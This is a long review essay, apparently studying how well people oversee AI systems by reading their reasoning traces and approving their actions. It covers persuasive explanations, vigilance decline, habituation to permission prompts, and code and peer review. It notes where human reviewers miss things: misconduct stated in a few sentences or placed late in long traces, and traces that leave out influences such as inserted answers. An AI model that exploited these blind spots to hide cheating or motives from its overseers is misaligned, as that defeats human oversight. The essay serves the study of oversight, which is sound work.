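In a study by Palod and colleagues, full traces raised people's acceptance of right answers by about 15 percentage points and left their acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. That looks like a small improvement in judgment, but it could be chance, since there were only about 100 right and 100 wrong answers in each group. Readers of full traces still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. Palod and colleagues conclude that traces persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are correct, but their figures for full traces don't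 support this.

A much larger experiment gives better evidence of persuasion. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 people without medical training whether photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole. An AI predicted the answer for each photograph and was right on 10 of every 12. When it was right, the prediction alone raised people's accuracy by 8.6 percentage points, and the prediction with a written explanation raised it by 13.4. When it was wrong, the prediction alone lowered accuracy by 14.6 points, and the prediction with an explanation lowered it by 21.1. A separate language model wrote the explanations to support whatever the AI had predicted, so they were more like one-sided arguments than reasoning traces.

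People who got explanations still did better overall, because the AI was usually right. If the effects stayed the same size, explanations would raise average accuracy whenever the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. This may partly explain why studies disagree, since people have little to gain from being persuaded in an experiment where the AI is wrong half the time. An explanation can therefore help a user who wants the best average result but hinder a reviewer whose job is to catch the remaining errors.

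### Where reasoning helped

The most encouraging result comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), in which 101 American radiologists diagnosed 20 cases from scans and short descriptions. Radiologists who saw GPT-4's diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

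Spitzer and colleagues' data offer little evidence that the reasoning helped doctors notice the AI's mistakes, although the researchers think it did. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, doctors followed the step-by-step version 30.4% of the time and the plain version 30.6% of the time. The step-by-step diagnoses were also better to begin with, at 80% correct against 75%. In the cases where every format was equally right or wrong, the reasoning had no significant effect, but there were fewer of these cases to compare.

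Doctors followed correct diagnoses somewhat more often when they came with step-by-step reasoning. This matches the entrance-exam study, where full traces gave people grounds to accept a right answer but did not help them reject a wrong one, which is more useful for oversight.

Expertise probably makes a difference. Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians on a harder task, naming skin diseases from photographs, and wrong advice did not reduce their accuracy. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a university article about the study, the lead author says that experts can check an explanation against what they know, but that for less experienced users, "the explanation itself may become part of the evidence that convinces them."

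The physicians' steady accuracy is weak support for this, because without AI their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, so bad advice couldn't lower it much. Medical students who did the same task deferred more to wrong advice than the physicians did, which is better support. But knowledge didn't protect everyone in the entrance-exam study. People who said they already knew the answer to a problem judged the AI correctly 80% of the time when they saw no reasoning and 64% of the time when they saw a full trace, though both figures probably rest on few answers.

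### When people know something the AI does not

A reviewer may know things that are not in the AI's input, such as what a customer really wants. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, tested whether people still use such knowledge after reading an AI's reasoning. They asked 752 people to act as hiring managers and make decisions about 40 candidates. For the first 20, the people and the AI both saw ratings of education and experience. For the other 20, the people also saw a rating of personality fit, which counted for more than either education or experience. The researchers told them that the AI could not see this rating.

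People first decided on their own. They then saw the AI's recommendation with no, brief or extensive reasoning, and made a final decision. They earned money for every correct decision.

| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI when both had the same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreed with the AI when people had the extra rating | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
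| Improvement in accuracy with the extra rating, in percentage points | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

Reasoning made people agree with the AI more often, especially when they had good grounds to disagree. Chen and colleagues conclude that it "crowds out" human knowledge. That is strong wording for a modest effect, since people who saw extensive reasoning still got most of the benefit of the extra rating. Reasoning also slightly raised accuracy in the first half of the experiment, so their smaller improvement may partly be due to having less to gain in the second.

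The reasoning was also tidier than a real trace. Chen and colleagues edited the output of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro so that the extensive version contained three lines of argument for the same recommendation and the brief version contained only the first. People might find a raw trace with more doubts and dead ends less persuasive.

### Traces written for the reader

If ordinary traces don't help much, it could be because developers train models to reach right answers rather than to write for readers. In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) prompted a model to divide its solution into self-contained steps, each with a goal, premises and a partial result. Readers could click a step to see which earlier steps it depended on, and correct a single step without starting again. Eighty people used either this format or a standard trace to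 check four answers, two of them wrong, to school maths problems.

People found the new format easier to use and more useful, but they did not judge answers better. They were right about 62% of the answers, against 68% for people with standard traces. Among people who recognised at least one wrong answer (13 of 37 with the new format and 24 of 43 with standard traces), those with the new format got the AI to correct 36% of the wrong answers, against 60% with standard traces. Neither difference was statistically significant. The study is too small to show that the format did harm, but it gives no sign that the format helped people judge or correct answers.

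Length is a likely reason. The new traces were about three times as long because each step repeated the context a reader needed to check it. In their six-format experiment, Lim and colleagues also found that people had high trust in the formats they liked and little willingness to verify them. Asking users which kind of trace they prefer is therefore a poor way to design one for oversight.

### Growing more confident in wrong answers

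In most of these experiments, people had only the AI's text and their own knowledge. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) let participants look things up. Their work is about scalable oversight, the search for ways people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

In a first experiment, 192 people discussed hard two-choice questions with a chatbot that was right 75% of the time on its own. They got 69% right, so they would have done better to accept all of the chatbot's answers. Others who also read AI-written arguments for both choices got 73%, which was not significantly different from the chatbot's score.

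Recchia and colleagues gave people much more time in their main experiment. They paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, people stated their confidence in each answer choice, read GPT-4's answer and stated their confidence again. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online before giving a final judgment. Half also got a list of points to investigate, written by GPT-4.

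The list did not improve accuracy. People with it got 73% of the answers right, compared with 74% for people without it and 75% for GPT-4 alone. For the questions GPT-4 had got wrong, experts later judged that only 39% of the suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

Research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answer when it was wrong, though less so than when it was right. One participant who became more confident in a wrong answer explained, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer."

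Failing to find a contradiction is some evidence that an answer is right, but it can't justify the rise in the freelancers' average confidence in wrong answers. Suppose a reader starts out 75% confident in each of 100 wrong answers, and research exposes 20 of them. Confidence in those 20 should fall to zero. Confidence in the other 80 should rise only to about 79%, because the reader knows that research often misses errors. Average confidence across all 100 would then fall to about 63%. The freelancers' average rose instead, so they seem to have given too much weight to finding nothing wrong.

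Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes. The participants' comments fit that explanation, but no group researched the questions before seeing GPT-4's answer. The experiment therefore can't rule out that the material participants found online was misleading, or that they couldn't understand it well enough to see that it conflicted with the answer.

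### Does fluent text feel like understanding?

A common explanation for misplaced confidence is that people mistake the ease of reading well-written text for understanding it. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), a paper on how people assess themselves when using AI, argues that people find it hard to tell whether they have understood an explanation or merely read a fluent one. If this is right, seeing the reasoning should raise people's confidence more than their accuracy, even when the reasoning is poor, as long as it reads well.

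In an experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions after seeing an AI's prediction and again after seeing its explanation. Their confidence rose after the explanation, while their accuracy went from 49.8% to 48.8%. Reconsidering the question might also have made them more confident. In the skin-lesion study, lay people followed correct predictions more readily with written explanations than with highlighted or comparison images, especially when dermatologists had rated the explanations as poor.

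In the entrance-exam study, people accepted the answer 87% of the time when they found the trace helpful and 36% of the time when they did not. The published percentages imply that about 45% of the answers with "helpful" traces were wrong, compared with about 56% of the others. Finding a trace helpful was therefore a weak sign that the answer was right, but people treated it as a strong one. Some may instead have called a trace helpful because they had already decided to believe the answer.

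Other results fit the fluency explanation less well. If full traces gave people a false sense of understanding, the full-trace group in the LSAT experiment should have estimated higher scores than the answer-only group, but the estimates were almost identical. Fernandes and colleagues still favour this explanation, because people who found the chatbot more interesting and exciting overestimated their scores more. In their statistical model, interest and excitement account for only about a fifth of the difference in overestimation between the two groups. People also rated the chatbot after finishing the problems, so believing they had done well may have made them enjoy it more.

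In the hiring experiment, extensive reasoning was no more persuasive than brief reasoning. None of these studies varied how fluent a trace was while keeping its content and length the same. The closest test is probably by Park and colleagues, whose readers flagged fewer traces when the wording was confident. Fluency could plausibly make people overconfident in AI answers, but the evidence is still indirect.

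### Persuasion or less checking?

People can accept a wrong answer because the text convinced them or because they did not check it. The hiring experiment is the best evidence that reasoning can persuade. Everyone made a paid decision of their own before seeing the AI's, so those who saw reasoning had not skipped the task. The freelancers also did the work, spending about 20 minutes on each question.

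Many people in the LSAT experiment hardly checked the chatbot's answers. About 35% of the full-trace group and 28% of the summary group described taking its answers or suggestions with little evaluation. Only 21% and 29%, respectively, said they worked out their own answer and compared it with the chatbot's. Fernandes and colleagues did not report the same breakdown for people who saw only answers, so it isn't clear whether the traces caused people to check less.

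The length of a trace could have that effect. About 10% of the full-trace group found the traces a burden, and some asked the chatbot to shorten them. If people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits, explanations should help more when they are easier to check, as they did in the maze studies by Vasconcelos and colleagues. Fernandes and colleagues mistakenly take this view to predict that a long, demanding explanation would reduce overreliance, so they present their results as evidence against it.

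Reduced checking needs a different remedy from persuasion. People who aren't checking may start if the trace is shorter, the stakes are higher or they have less other work. People persuaded by the text could reread it more carefully and become even surer. They need something to compare it with, such as a judgment they made before seeing the AI's answer or a good argument for the other side. Even an independent source may not be enough if, like the freelancers, they don't know the subject well enough to recognise a contradiction.

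To find out why readers miss errors, researchers could plant an obvious one, such as a wrong sum, and one backed by a convincing argument. Readers who are not checking should miss both, while readers who check but are easily persuaded should catch only the obvious one.

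## Does detection fall with time, length or repeated success?

No published experiment on finding errors in full reasoning traces seems to have varied time on task, trace length or the share of flawed traces. Park and colleagues gave each reader a single trace, so their results give a starting hit rate but don't show whether it changes. The nearest evidence comes from people who checked an agent's code, approved its commands or judged short texts. Some got worse over time, some did not change, and one group improved after seeing its mistakes.

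Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer", because supervising AI agents reduces the attention and skill that the work requires. Their position paper draws on research into older automation, studies of AI use in general and developers' own accounts. This is good reason to test whether people who read traces get worse at finding errors, but the paper does not measure that.

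### Programmers checking an agent's code

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's first attempt was correct on one task, failed the provided tests on another, and had a silent defect, which the tests did not catch, on the third. The instructions warned that the tests covered only basic functionality. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples or question the agent.

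One silent defect was in a billing function that ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not expose it, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with usable results. After 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were nearly as confident when they had missed a defect as when they had fixed one, so asking reviewers how sure they are would do little to identify their misses.

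If supervising the agent had simply worn people down, they would have done worse in the second round. They did much better.

| Share of silent-defect tasks in which participants... | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| did some checking beyond the required tests | 92% | 91% |
| checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 50% | 63% |
| produced evidence that could expose the defect | 42% | 57% |
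| recognised the defect | 31% | 54% |
| fixed it | 28% | 51% |

Participants checked about as often in both rounds, but in the second they chose better checks and understood the results better. In the first round, they produced revealing evidence in 15 tasks and overlooked what it meant in four of them. In the second, they produced such evidence in 20 tasks and overlooked what it meant in one.

The most likely reason for the improvement is that participants saw between rounds how their first three solutions had turned out. No group did both rounds without feedback, so practice may also have helped. Some participants may have become more suspicious. One said that failing a task suggested "there might be a trap in the questions". Dissanayake and colleagues report no false-alarm rate for the correct tasks, so it isn't clear whether people became better at telling good code from bad or just more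 willing to doubt any code.

The experiment also provides tentative evidence about repeated success. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a failure makes people more careful and that a single success may undo this.

They call this evidence suggestive, and it is weaker than it looks. The 11 tasks came from only six people. The tasks also varied greatly in difficulty. Participants fixed 8% of the silent defects in the hardest task and 75% in the easiest, although the difference between the two groups remained after adjusting for difficulty. Participants who met the silent defect before that round's visible failure fixed 39%. If a correct task merely cancelled the effect of the failure, the rate should have returned to about 39%, not fallen to 9%.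 The published counts also disagree by one. A 40% success rate on the 35 tasks that followed a visible failure means 14 fixes, but the two groups' counts, 12 and 1, add up to 13. One more fix among the 11 tasks would double that group's rate.

The 2026 paper *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* describes an experiment that more directly varied how many AI errors people saw. However, it measured how much they would then bid to use the AI, not whether they caught its errors.

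Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study reviewed code, which they could check by running it, whereas a person reading an argument has no equivalent test. Two thirds of the tasks also started with a defect, so participants had little reason to think defects were rare.

### Detection over a session

The clearest decline appears in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code is a coding agent that, in manual mode, asks the user's permission before acting. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, researchers changed the text of one permission prompt in each session to show a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

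Research on long watches and rare targets would predict this pattern, but the experiment has weaknesses. Each tester saw one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Anthropic does not say whether the researchers randomized when each tester saw it. If they did not, the late group may contain more people who approve everything, because quick approvals get a person through more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, so some may have noticed the danger and not cared. The results include no figure for how often testers refused safe commands. Anthropic published the results to support replacing these prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

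Even with those reservations, this is the best evidence that people get worse at supervising an AI as they approve more of its actions. It also suggests that most of this failure was present from the start, since testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 95% later. However, a permission prompt is much shorter than a reasoning trace, and people can answer it without reading it.

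Results from studies of people judging short texts are less consistent. In *Interrupting the Chain*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) asked people whether news texts were real or fake and whether a person or a machine had written them. Participants recognised 71.2% of the fake news in their first ten judgments and 60.9% in judgments 21 to 30. Their accuracy at telling human from machine writing stayed at about 56%. But the 504 participants made only 2,438 judgments in total, so fewer than a quarter of them could have made 21 or more. Those who continued that long may have differed from those who left, and Loth and colleagues treat the decline as exploratory.

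In *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), judges compared pairs of documents and chose the one that seemed human. Their performance did not change between the early, middle and late parts of a session. But overall their choices split 46% to 54%, so their accuracy had very little room to fall.

The only results over time with real traces have the same problem. In the experiment by Levy and colleagues, readers took about 81 seconds per question at the start of the hour-long test and about 43 seconds by the end. Their accuracy held steady, but it averaged only four percentage points above guessing and could hardly have fallen. Levy and colleagues may be right to conclude that readers became more efficient rather than tired, but on a task that people can do well, halving the reading time might make them miss many more errors.

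### Longer traces

People find long traces hard to check. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), people who had tried to diagnose reasoning errors said that long traces overloaded them. They also had trouble connecting premises to conclusions when the model corrected itself or branched off. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), people rated summaries of DeepSeek-R1's traces as easier to understand than the raw traces. Both findings concern how hard the traces felt to read, and people might still find as many errors in a difficult trace as in an easier one.

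Comparing ordinary long traces with ordinary short ones could not settle whether detection falls with length, because wrong answers tend to come with longer traces. *ShorterBetter* (2025) describes a test in which two small models answered 150 problems ten times each. On problems that a model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, the traces for wrong answers were longer by an average of 5,541 tokens for one model and 5,910 for the other. The extra text would take 17 to 19 minutes to read at an ordinary pace.

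A reader who noticed this pattern could get a respectable hit rate by flagging long traces without reading them. Detection would then appear to improve with length, even though the reader had found no errors. The gap may be smaller in current models, but an experiment on length would still have to put the same error into short and long versions of the same trace.

### Approvals outside the laboratory

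Anthropic has also studied how people's use of Claude Code changes with experience. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic attributes this to new users approving each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

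The interruptions suggest that experienced users have not stopped watching. But nobody knows how many harmful actions they missed, and interruptions could rise because the agent no longer stops to ask for approval. Anthropic's account, reposted in The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), adds that manual approval was the default, so some users may simply have switched to the setting they preferred. People who found the agent unreliable had probably stopped using it long before their 750th session.

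Developers' descriptions point more clearly to a loss of care. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said they became less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped the review when they were in a hurry. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who used coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely. Because care with code did not always extend to actions, it is risky to assume that people review reasoning traces the way they review either one.

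Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents. Most commands are safe, so the high approval rate does not prove carelessness. The plan rejections suggest that people push back when they have something substantial to read, although they may only have wanted something different. A plan is closer to a reasoning trace than a one-line command is, so the decline among Anthropic's testers may overstate the decline that trace readers would show.

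*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) covered a longer period, using records of 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' code on GitHub during seven months of 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Reviewers also left 22% fewer comments per review in the last tenth of their reviews than in the first. Approval of human-written code in the same projects did not rise, so these reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

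The researchers favour habituation as the explanation, but better code would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments, and they had no measure of code quality. All the agents may have improved during those months. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), a later analysis of the same records, describes the change as small and gradual, and finds that comments did not become less specific or less useful. This is only weak evidence against habituation, because someone who approves code without reading it leaves no comment to analyse.

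### An experiment that could decide the matter

Researchers could answer the question by varying time, length and error rate separately while people read real traces. Readers would have no other task and would not see a machine monitor's verdict, so complacency and automation bias would not affect the comparison. They would say whether each trace was flawed and, if so, point to the faulty step.

Errors would appear in 20% of traces for some readers and 2% for others. Each error would appear early for some readers and late for others, and in a short trace for some and a long one for others. Otherwise, a few hard errors in one condition could look like a decline in detection, which is a real risk because difficulty varied so much between the Python tasks. Readers would not be told which errors they had missed, because feedback may have caused the programmers' improvement in the second round.

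Researchers would need to record false alarms as well as hits to tell a loss of sensitivity from a stricter criterion. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), for example, examined 4,551 judgments by AI models acting as reviewers. More elaborate traces did not make the models miss errors, but they made some models reject correct work. This was a change in criterion rather than sensitivity, which a study measuring only accuracy would not have identified.

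The expensive part is collecting enough flawed traces. Suppose that the hit rate falls from 70% to 55% between the first and second halves of readers' shifts. To have an 80% chance of detecting this fall, at the usual 5% significance level, the number of flawed traces needed in each half is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.70 × 0.30 + 0.55 × 0.45] ÷ (0.70 − 0.55)² ≈ 160

If 2% of traces are flawed, a reader who checks 200 sees four flawed ones, two in each half. The experiment therefore needs about 80 readers. At ten minutes per trace, each reader works for about 33 hours, for a total of about 2,700 hours.

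This is too much work for one sitting, so readers might work eight shifts of about four hours, with 25 traces in each. Comparing the first and second halves of each shift would show the effect of time on watch. Comparing the first four shifts with the last four would show what happens as people get used to a model that is nearly always right.

The formula treats every flawed trace as independent, but one reader's results tend to be correlated because some readers are more careful than others. If the correlation is 0.2, four flawed traces from one reader provide only as much information as 2.5 from separate people. This matters most when comparing different groups, such as readers who see many errors and readers who see few. It matters less when comparing the two halves, because the same readers contribute to both and stable differences between readers largely cancel out. The estimate would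 still be less certain if readers declined at different rates.

The table shows the reading time needed to detect the same fall for each combination of length and error rate, before adjusting for this clustering.

| Time to read one trace | Share of traces flawed | Traces to read | Total reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 20% | 1,600 | 270 hours |
| 10 minutes | 2% | 16,000 | 2,700 hours |
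| 60 minutes | 20% | 1,600 | 1,600 hours |
| 60 minutes | 2% | 16,000 | 16,000 hours |

All four together would take about 20,500 hours. At a hypothetical wage of $50 an hour, they would cost roughly $1 million, which is too much for most university laboratories but which a large AI developer could easily afford. The 2,700-hour version would cost about $135,000.

Researchers could save most of this money by making 20% of the traces flawed throughout the experiment. They would learn something about how time and length affect detection, but because of the low-prevalence effect, the hit rates would probably be higher than in ordinary work. Even 2% may be far above the rate of serious misconduct. If one trace in 10,000 contained it, the same experiment would need 3.2 million traces and about 530,000 hours of reading at ten minutes each. To estimate how well people detect misconduct that rare,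 researchers will have to extrapolate from more common errors.

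## How does reading a trace differ from watching a display?

Until someone runs that experiment, predictions about trace readers have to come from research on other tasks. A page of reasoning differs from a radar screen or a cockpit display in several ways, and some should make errors easier to detect while others should make them harder. Peer reviewers, programmers checking code and mathematicians judging proofs do work that is much closer to trace reading, and some of them miss most of the errors.

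### Text that stays on the page

A trace stays on the page, so readers whose attention lapses can reread what they missed, which Mackworth's watchers could not do. This should help a lot, but only if readers notice the lapse.

Skilled readers go back to lines they have already read. *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs* (Inglis and Alcock, 2012) tracked the eye movements of 12 research mathematicians and 18 first-year undergraduates as they judged whether six short proofs were valid. The mathematicians first looked at the last line halfway through their reading time, while the students first looked at it about two thirds of the way through. The mathematicians also moved their eyes between lines about 79 times per proof, compared with 53 for the students. *Watching mathematicians read mathematics* (Inglis and Alcock, 2018) recorded experts reading entire research papers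 and found no evidence of skimming.

Readers of a trace control the pace, which helps if they slow down for the hard steps. They can also hurry or stop early, as people did in the picture searches by Wolfe and colleagues when targets were rare. Self-pacing therefore probably removes the strain of a fast display but makes the low-prevalence effect more likely.

Searching a trace helps when the reader can guess the wording. A reviewer can search for "delete" in a few seconds, even if the trace would take an hour to read, but they can't find a false premise by searching for a word.

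Reading only a sample of a trace saves time, but the reviewer will probably miss anything stated in just a few sentences. Suppose an agent states a plan to cheat in one sentence of a 1,000-sentence trace. A reviewer who reads a random tenth of the sentences has a 10% chance of seeing it. If the plan appears in five sentences, the chance of seeing it at least once is about 41%.

Reading only the sentences that matter would be better, but they are hard to pick out. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured how much each step of a trace mattered by restarting the model many times from that point and counting how often it reached the same answer. In one geometry problem, the model twice wrote that it might have made an error and should check. The first check changed nothing. The second uncovered a wrong sign and raised the chance of reaching the final answer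 from about 52% to 94%. AI judges that read the text identified the important steps better than a crude baseline but far from perfectly, and nobody has given people the same task.

Several people can also check the same trace. A test of AI reviewers suggests how much this might help. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, put 100 errors into ten psychology papers and had 11 AI systems or settings review the papers. The best caught 71 errors, and together they caught 93. If their misses had been independent, they would almost certainly have caught all 100. The seven errors they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from the paper.

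More readers also raise more false alarms, which Litvak did not measure. In the experiment by Lim and colleagues, readers wrongly flagged 14% of sound traces. If three such readers judged independently and any one of them could flag a trace, they would flag 36% of the sound ones. Splitting a long trace between readers avoids this, but then no reader can see a contradiction between the first part and the last.

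### Errors that nobody has described in advance

Trace readers have to decide for themselves what counts as an error, whereas Mackworth's watchers knew what a target looked like. This difference should make errors harder to detect, and it also makes detection harder to measure.

Even experts can disagree about whether a proof is valid. Three of the six proofs in the 2012 experiment contained clear mistakes, and all 12 mathematicians rejected all three. On the other three proofs they split 7 to 5, 5 to 7 and 6 to 6. Five mathematicians rejected a proof that earlier researchers had labelled "The Real Thing". Some objected to a proof's organisation and others to its unstated assumptions. Because of this, Inglis and Alcock declined to score anyone's answers as correct. A company that measures its trace reviewers' false alarms will face the same difficulty, since a careful reviewer may flag a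 gap that another considers too obvious to fill.

Finding an error in an argument also takes understanding. The students rejected the flawed proofs only 26 times out of 54 (48%), although they had completed two semesters of proof-based courses. One of these proofs depended on the claim that every number that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4 has a prime factor that does the same. 9 is a counterexample, because its only prime factor is 3. Eight of the 18 students accepted the proof, and they could have read that claim with full attention and still believed it. In the vigilance experiments that used words, participants already had the knowledge they needed, such as that a llama has four legs.

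The students rejected "The Real Thing" about as often as the mathematicians did, 39% of the time against 42%. If that proof is sound, these are false-alarm rates, and the students rejected fewer of the flawed proofs because they were less able to tell flawed proofs from sound ones, rather than because they were less willing to reject a proof. Their d′, which measures that ability, would be only about 0.2. One proof is weak evidence of a false-alarm rate, but the gap in hits is large, with 26 of 54 for the students and 36 of 36 for the mathematicians.

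Students and mathematicians did not differ significantly in reading time, so how long reviewers spend on a trace would be a poor guide to whether they understood it. Students spent 55% of their time on formulas, and mathematicians spent 45%. In the proof with the false claim about remainders, mathematicians also looked back from one line to the previous one more often, especially where a step needed a justification missing from the proof. Inglis and Alcock interpret this as a search for the missing justification. However, six of the steps needed one and only two did not, so mathematicians might have produced the same pattern by looking back more everywhere.

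A trace also gives reasons to believe its conclusion, whereas a blank radar screen gives an operator no argument that the sea is empty. Those reasons should make errors harder to find, since explanations have often made people more likely to follow wrong AI advice. Asking people to read critically may not change much. In *Reading proofs for validation and comprehension*, Panse, Alcock and Inglis (2018) told experts and novices to understand one proof and assess the validity of another. The readers' eye movements differed negligibly between the two tasks, though they may still have thought differently about the two proofs.

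Finally, readers may ask a model to solve problems they could not solve themselves. They are then closer to the position of the students than to that of the mathematicians in the proof experiment, who could have written every proof they judged. Such readers are likely to miss errors through lack of knowledge rather than boredom or trust.

### Peer reviewers and programmers

Medical peer reviewers are experts who read at their own pace and whose job is to find fault. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) inserted nine major and five minor errors into each of three papers and sent them to reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. The trial involved 607 reviewers, and according to *Keep calm and carry on*, between 418 and 522 of them reviewed each paper. On average, they reported 2.58, 2.71 and 3.0 of the nine major errors in the three papers, or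 roughly three in ten.

They missed the others even though they did not rush. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a systematic review that covers the same training trial, reports that trained reviewers spent an average of 117 minutes reviewing and the rest spent 109.

Reviewers may have noticed some of the errors they didn't report, since someone who has found a fatal flaw has little reason to list eight more. But Schroter and colleagues found that reviewers who did not reject the papers reported fewer errors than those who did. Over 60% of the reviewers who rejected the papers identified biased randomisation (an unfair method of assigning patients to treatments), compared with less than 40% of the others. Finding the flaw may have led reviewers to reject the paper, or they may have looked harder because they already had a poor opinion of it. Park and colleagues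 found a similar link between readers' opinion of a verdict and how readily they flagged the reasoning.

Programmers find more defects when they review their own code slowly. Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, analysed two sets of programs, one of 371 and one of 246, whose developers had followed a prescribed process. At 200 lines an hour or less, developers found more than half of the defects in their code and nearly two thirds of those in their designs. Review pace affected how many defects they removed even after the researchers accounted for differences in ability.

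| Task | Readers | Errors found | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging short proofs | 12 mathematicians | 36 of 36 verdicts on flawed proofs | About 15 to 20 seconds a line |
| Judging short proofs | 18 undergraduates | 26 of 54 verdicts on flawed proofs | About 15 to 20 seconds a line |
| Reviewing medical papers | *BMJ* reviewers | 29% to 33% of major errors | Just under two hours a paper |
| Reviewing one's own code | Software developers | More than half of defects | At least 18 seconds a line |

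The pace for the proofs is an estimate based on how long people looked at each part of the text. It is close to the recommended pace for code, although the tasks are very different. At 18 seconds a sentence, checking a 20,000-token trace of roughly 1,000 sentences would take five hours, compared with about one hour to read it straight through. Many sentences in a trace repeat earlier ones or need no checking, so five hours is probably too high, but one hour is probably too low.

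### Length

Evidence from code review suggests that people find fewer errors in long texts, and fewer towards the end. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* reports that reviewers found fewer defects per line when they had more code to read, and gives 200 lines as a good limit and 400 as the maximum. The data come from a tool vendor, and large changes may contain fewer defects per line anyway, for example when a programmer renames something in a hundred places.

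Comparing the start and end of the same review partly avoids this problem. Shape of Code's *Impact of number of files on number of review comments* (2022) reanalysed data on 219,476 proposed changes to 138 Java projects and found that comments fell by around 16% with each additional file. At that rate, the fifth file gets half as many comments as the first. But comments are a rough measure of defects found, and the later files may have needed fewer comments.

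An experiment by the same researchers rules out this explanation. They gave 106 people two files with one planted defect in each and switched the order for some of them. For one defect, the odds of finding it were 64% lower when its file came last. If half of the people found it when its file came first, about a quarter would find it when its file came last. Order made no difference to the other defect. Two files are too few to exhaust anyone, so people probably give less care to whatever comes later, at least for some kinds of error. An agent's misconduct may well come late in its trace, after its honest attempts have failed.

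### Expertise

Expertise seemed to make an enormous difference in the proof experiment, but research on peer review suggests that it hardly matters. *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers* (Callaham and Tercier, 2007) examined 2,856 reviews by 306 reviewers and found that academic rank, formal training in statistics and most other measures of experience did not predict how highly editors rated the reviews.

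These findings are compatible. Nearly everyone who reviews for a specialist journal already knows the subject, so the reviewers included no group like the first-year students. Editors also rated the quality of the reviews rather than counting errors against a known list. Readers probably need enough knowledge to follow the argument, and further credentials add less than one might expect. Testing trace reviewers on traces with known errors would make more sense than selecting them by their qualifications.

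### Time

There is less evidence about how performance changes over time. A code-review study summarised on mikeconley.ca, a programmer's blog, found that reviewers became much less effective after about an hour. Of these comparisons, only this one concerns change within a single session. Fatigue could explain the drop, but reviewers also find the easy defects first, so they would find fewer later on even if they never tired.

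Over longer periods the results conflict. The *BMJ* reviewers found slightly more errors in the third paper than in the first, but the papers differed and many reviewers had received training in between. *Why training and specialization is needed for peer review* cites evidence that reviewers' performance declines over time. Neither result is strong evidence about someone who reads traces every day, because journal reviewers review only occasionally.

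### What the trace leaves out

Peer reviewers are poor at noticing omissions. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which they identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a group of randomised trials. Reviewers can at least use a checklist of what a trial report should contain, but someone reading a trace can't use one to discover that the model had a motive it did not write down. Rest, training or more time won't help them find it in the text either.

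Models' reasoning traces leave out things that influence them. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes tests from 2025 in which researchers inserted an answer into the prompt and checked whether the models mentioned using it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Those models are now old, and inserting an answer is an artificial test.

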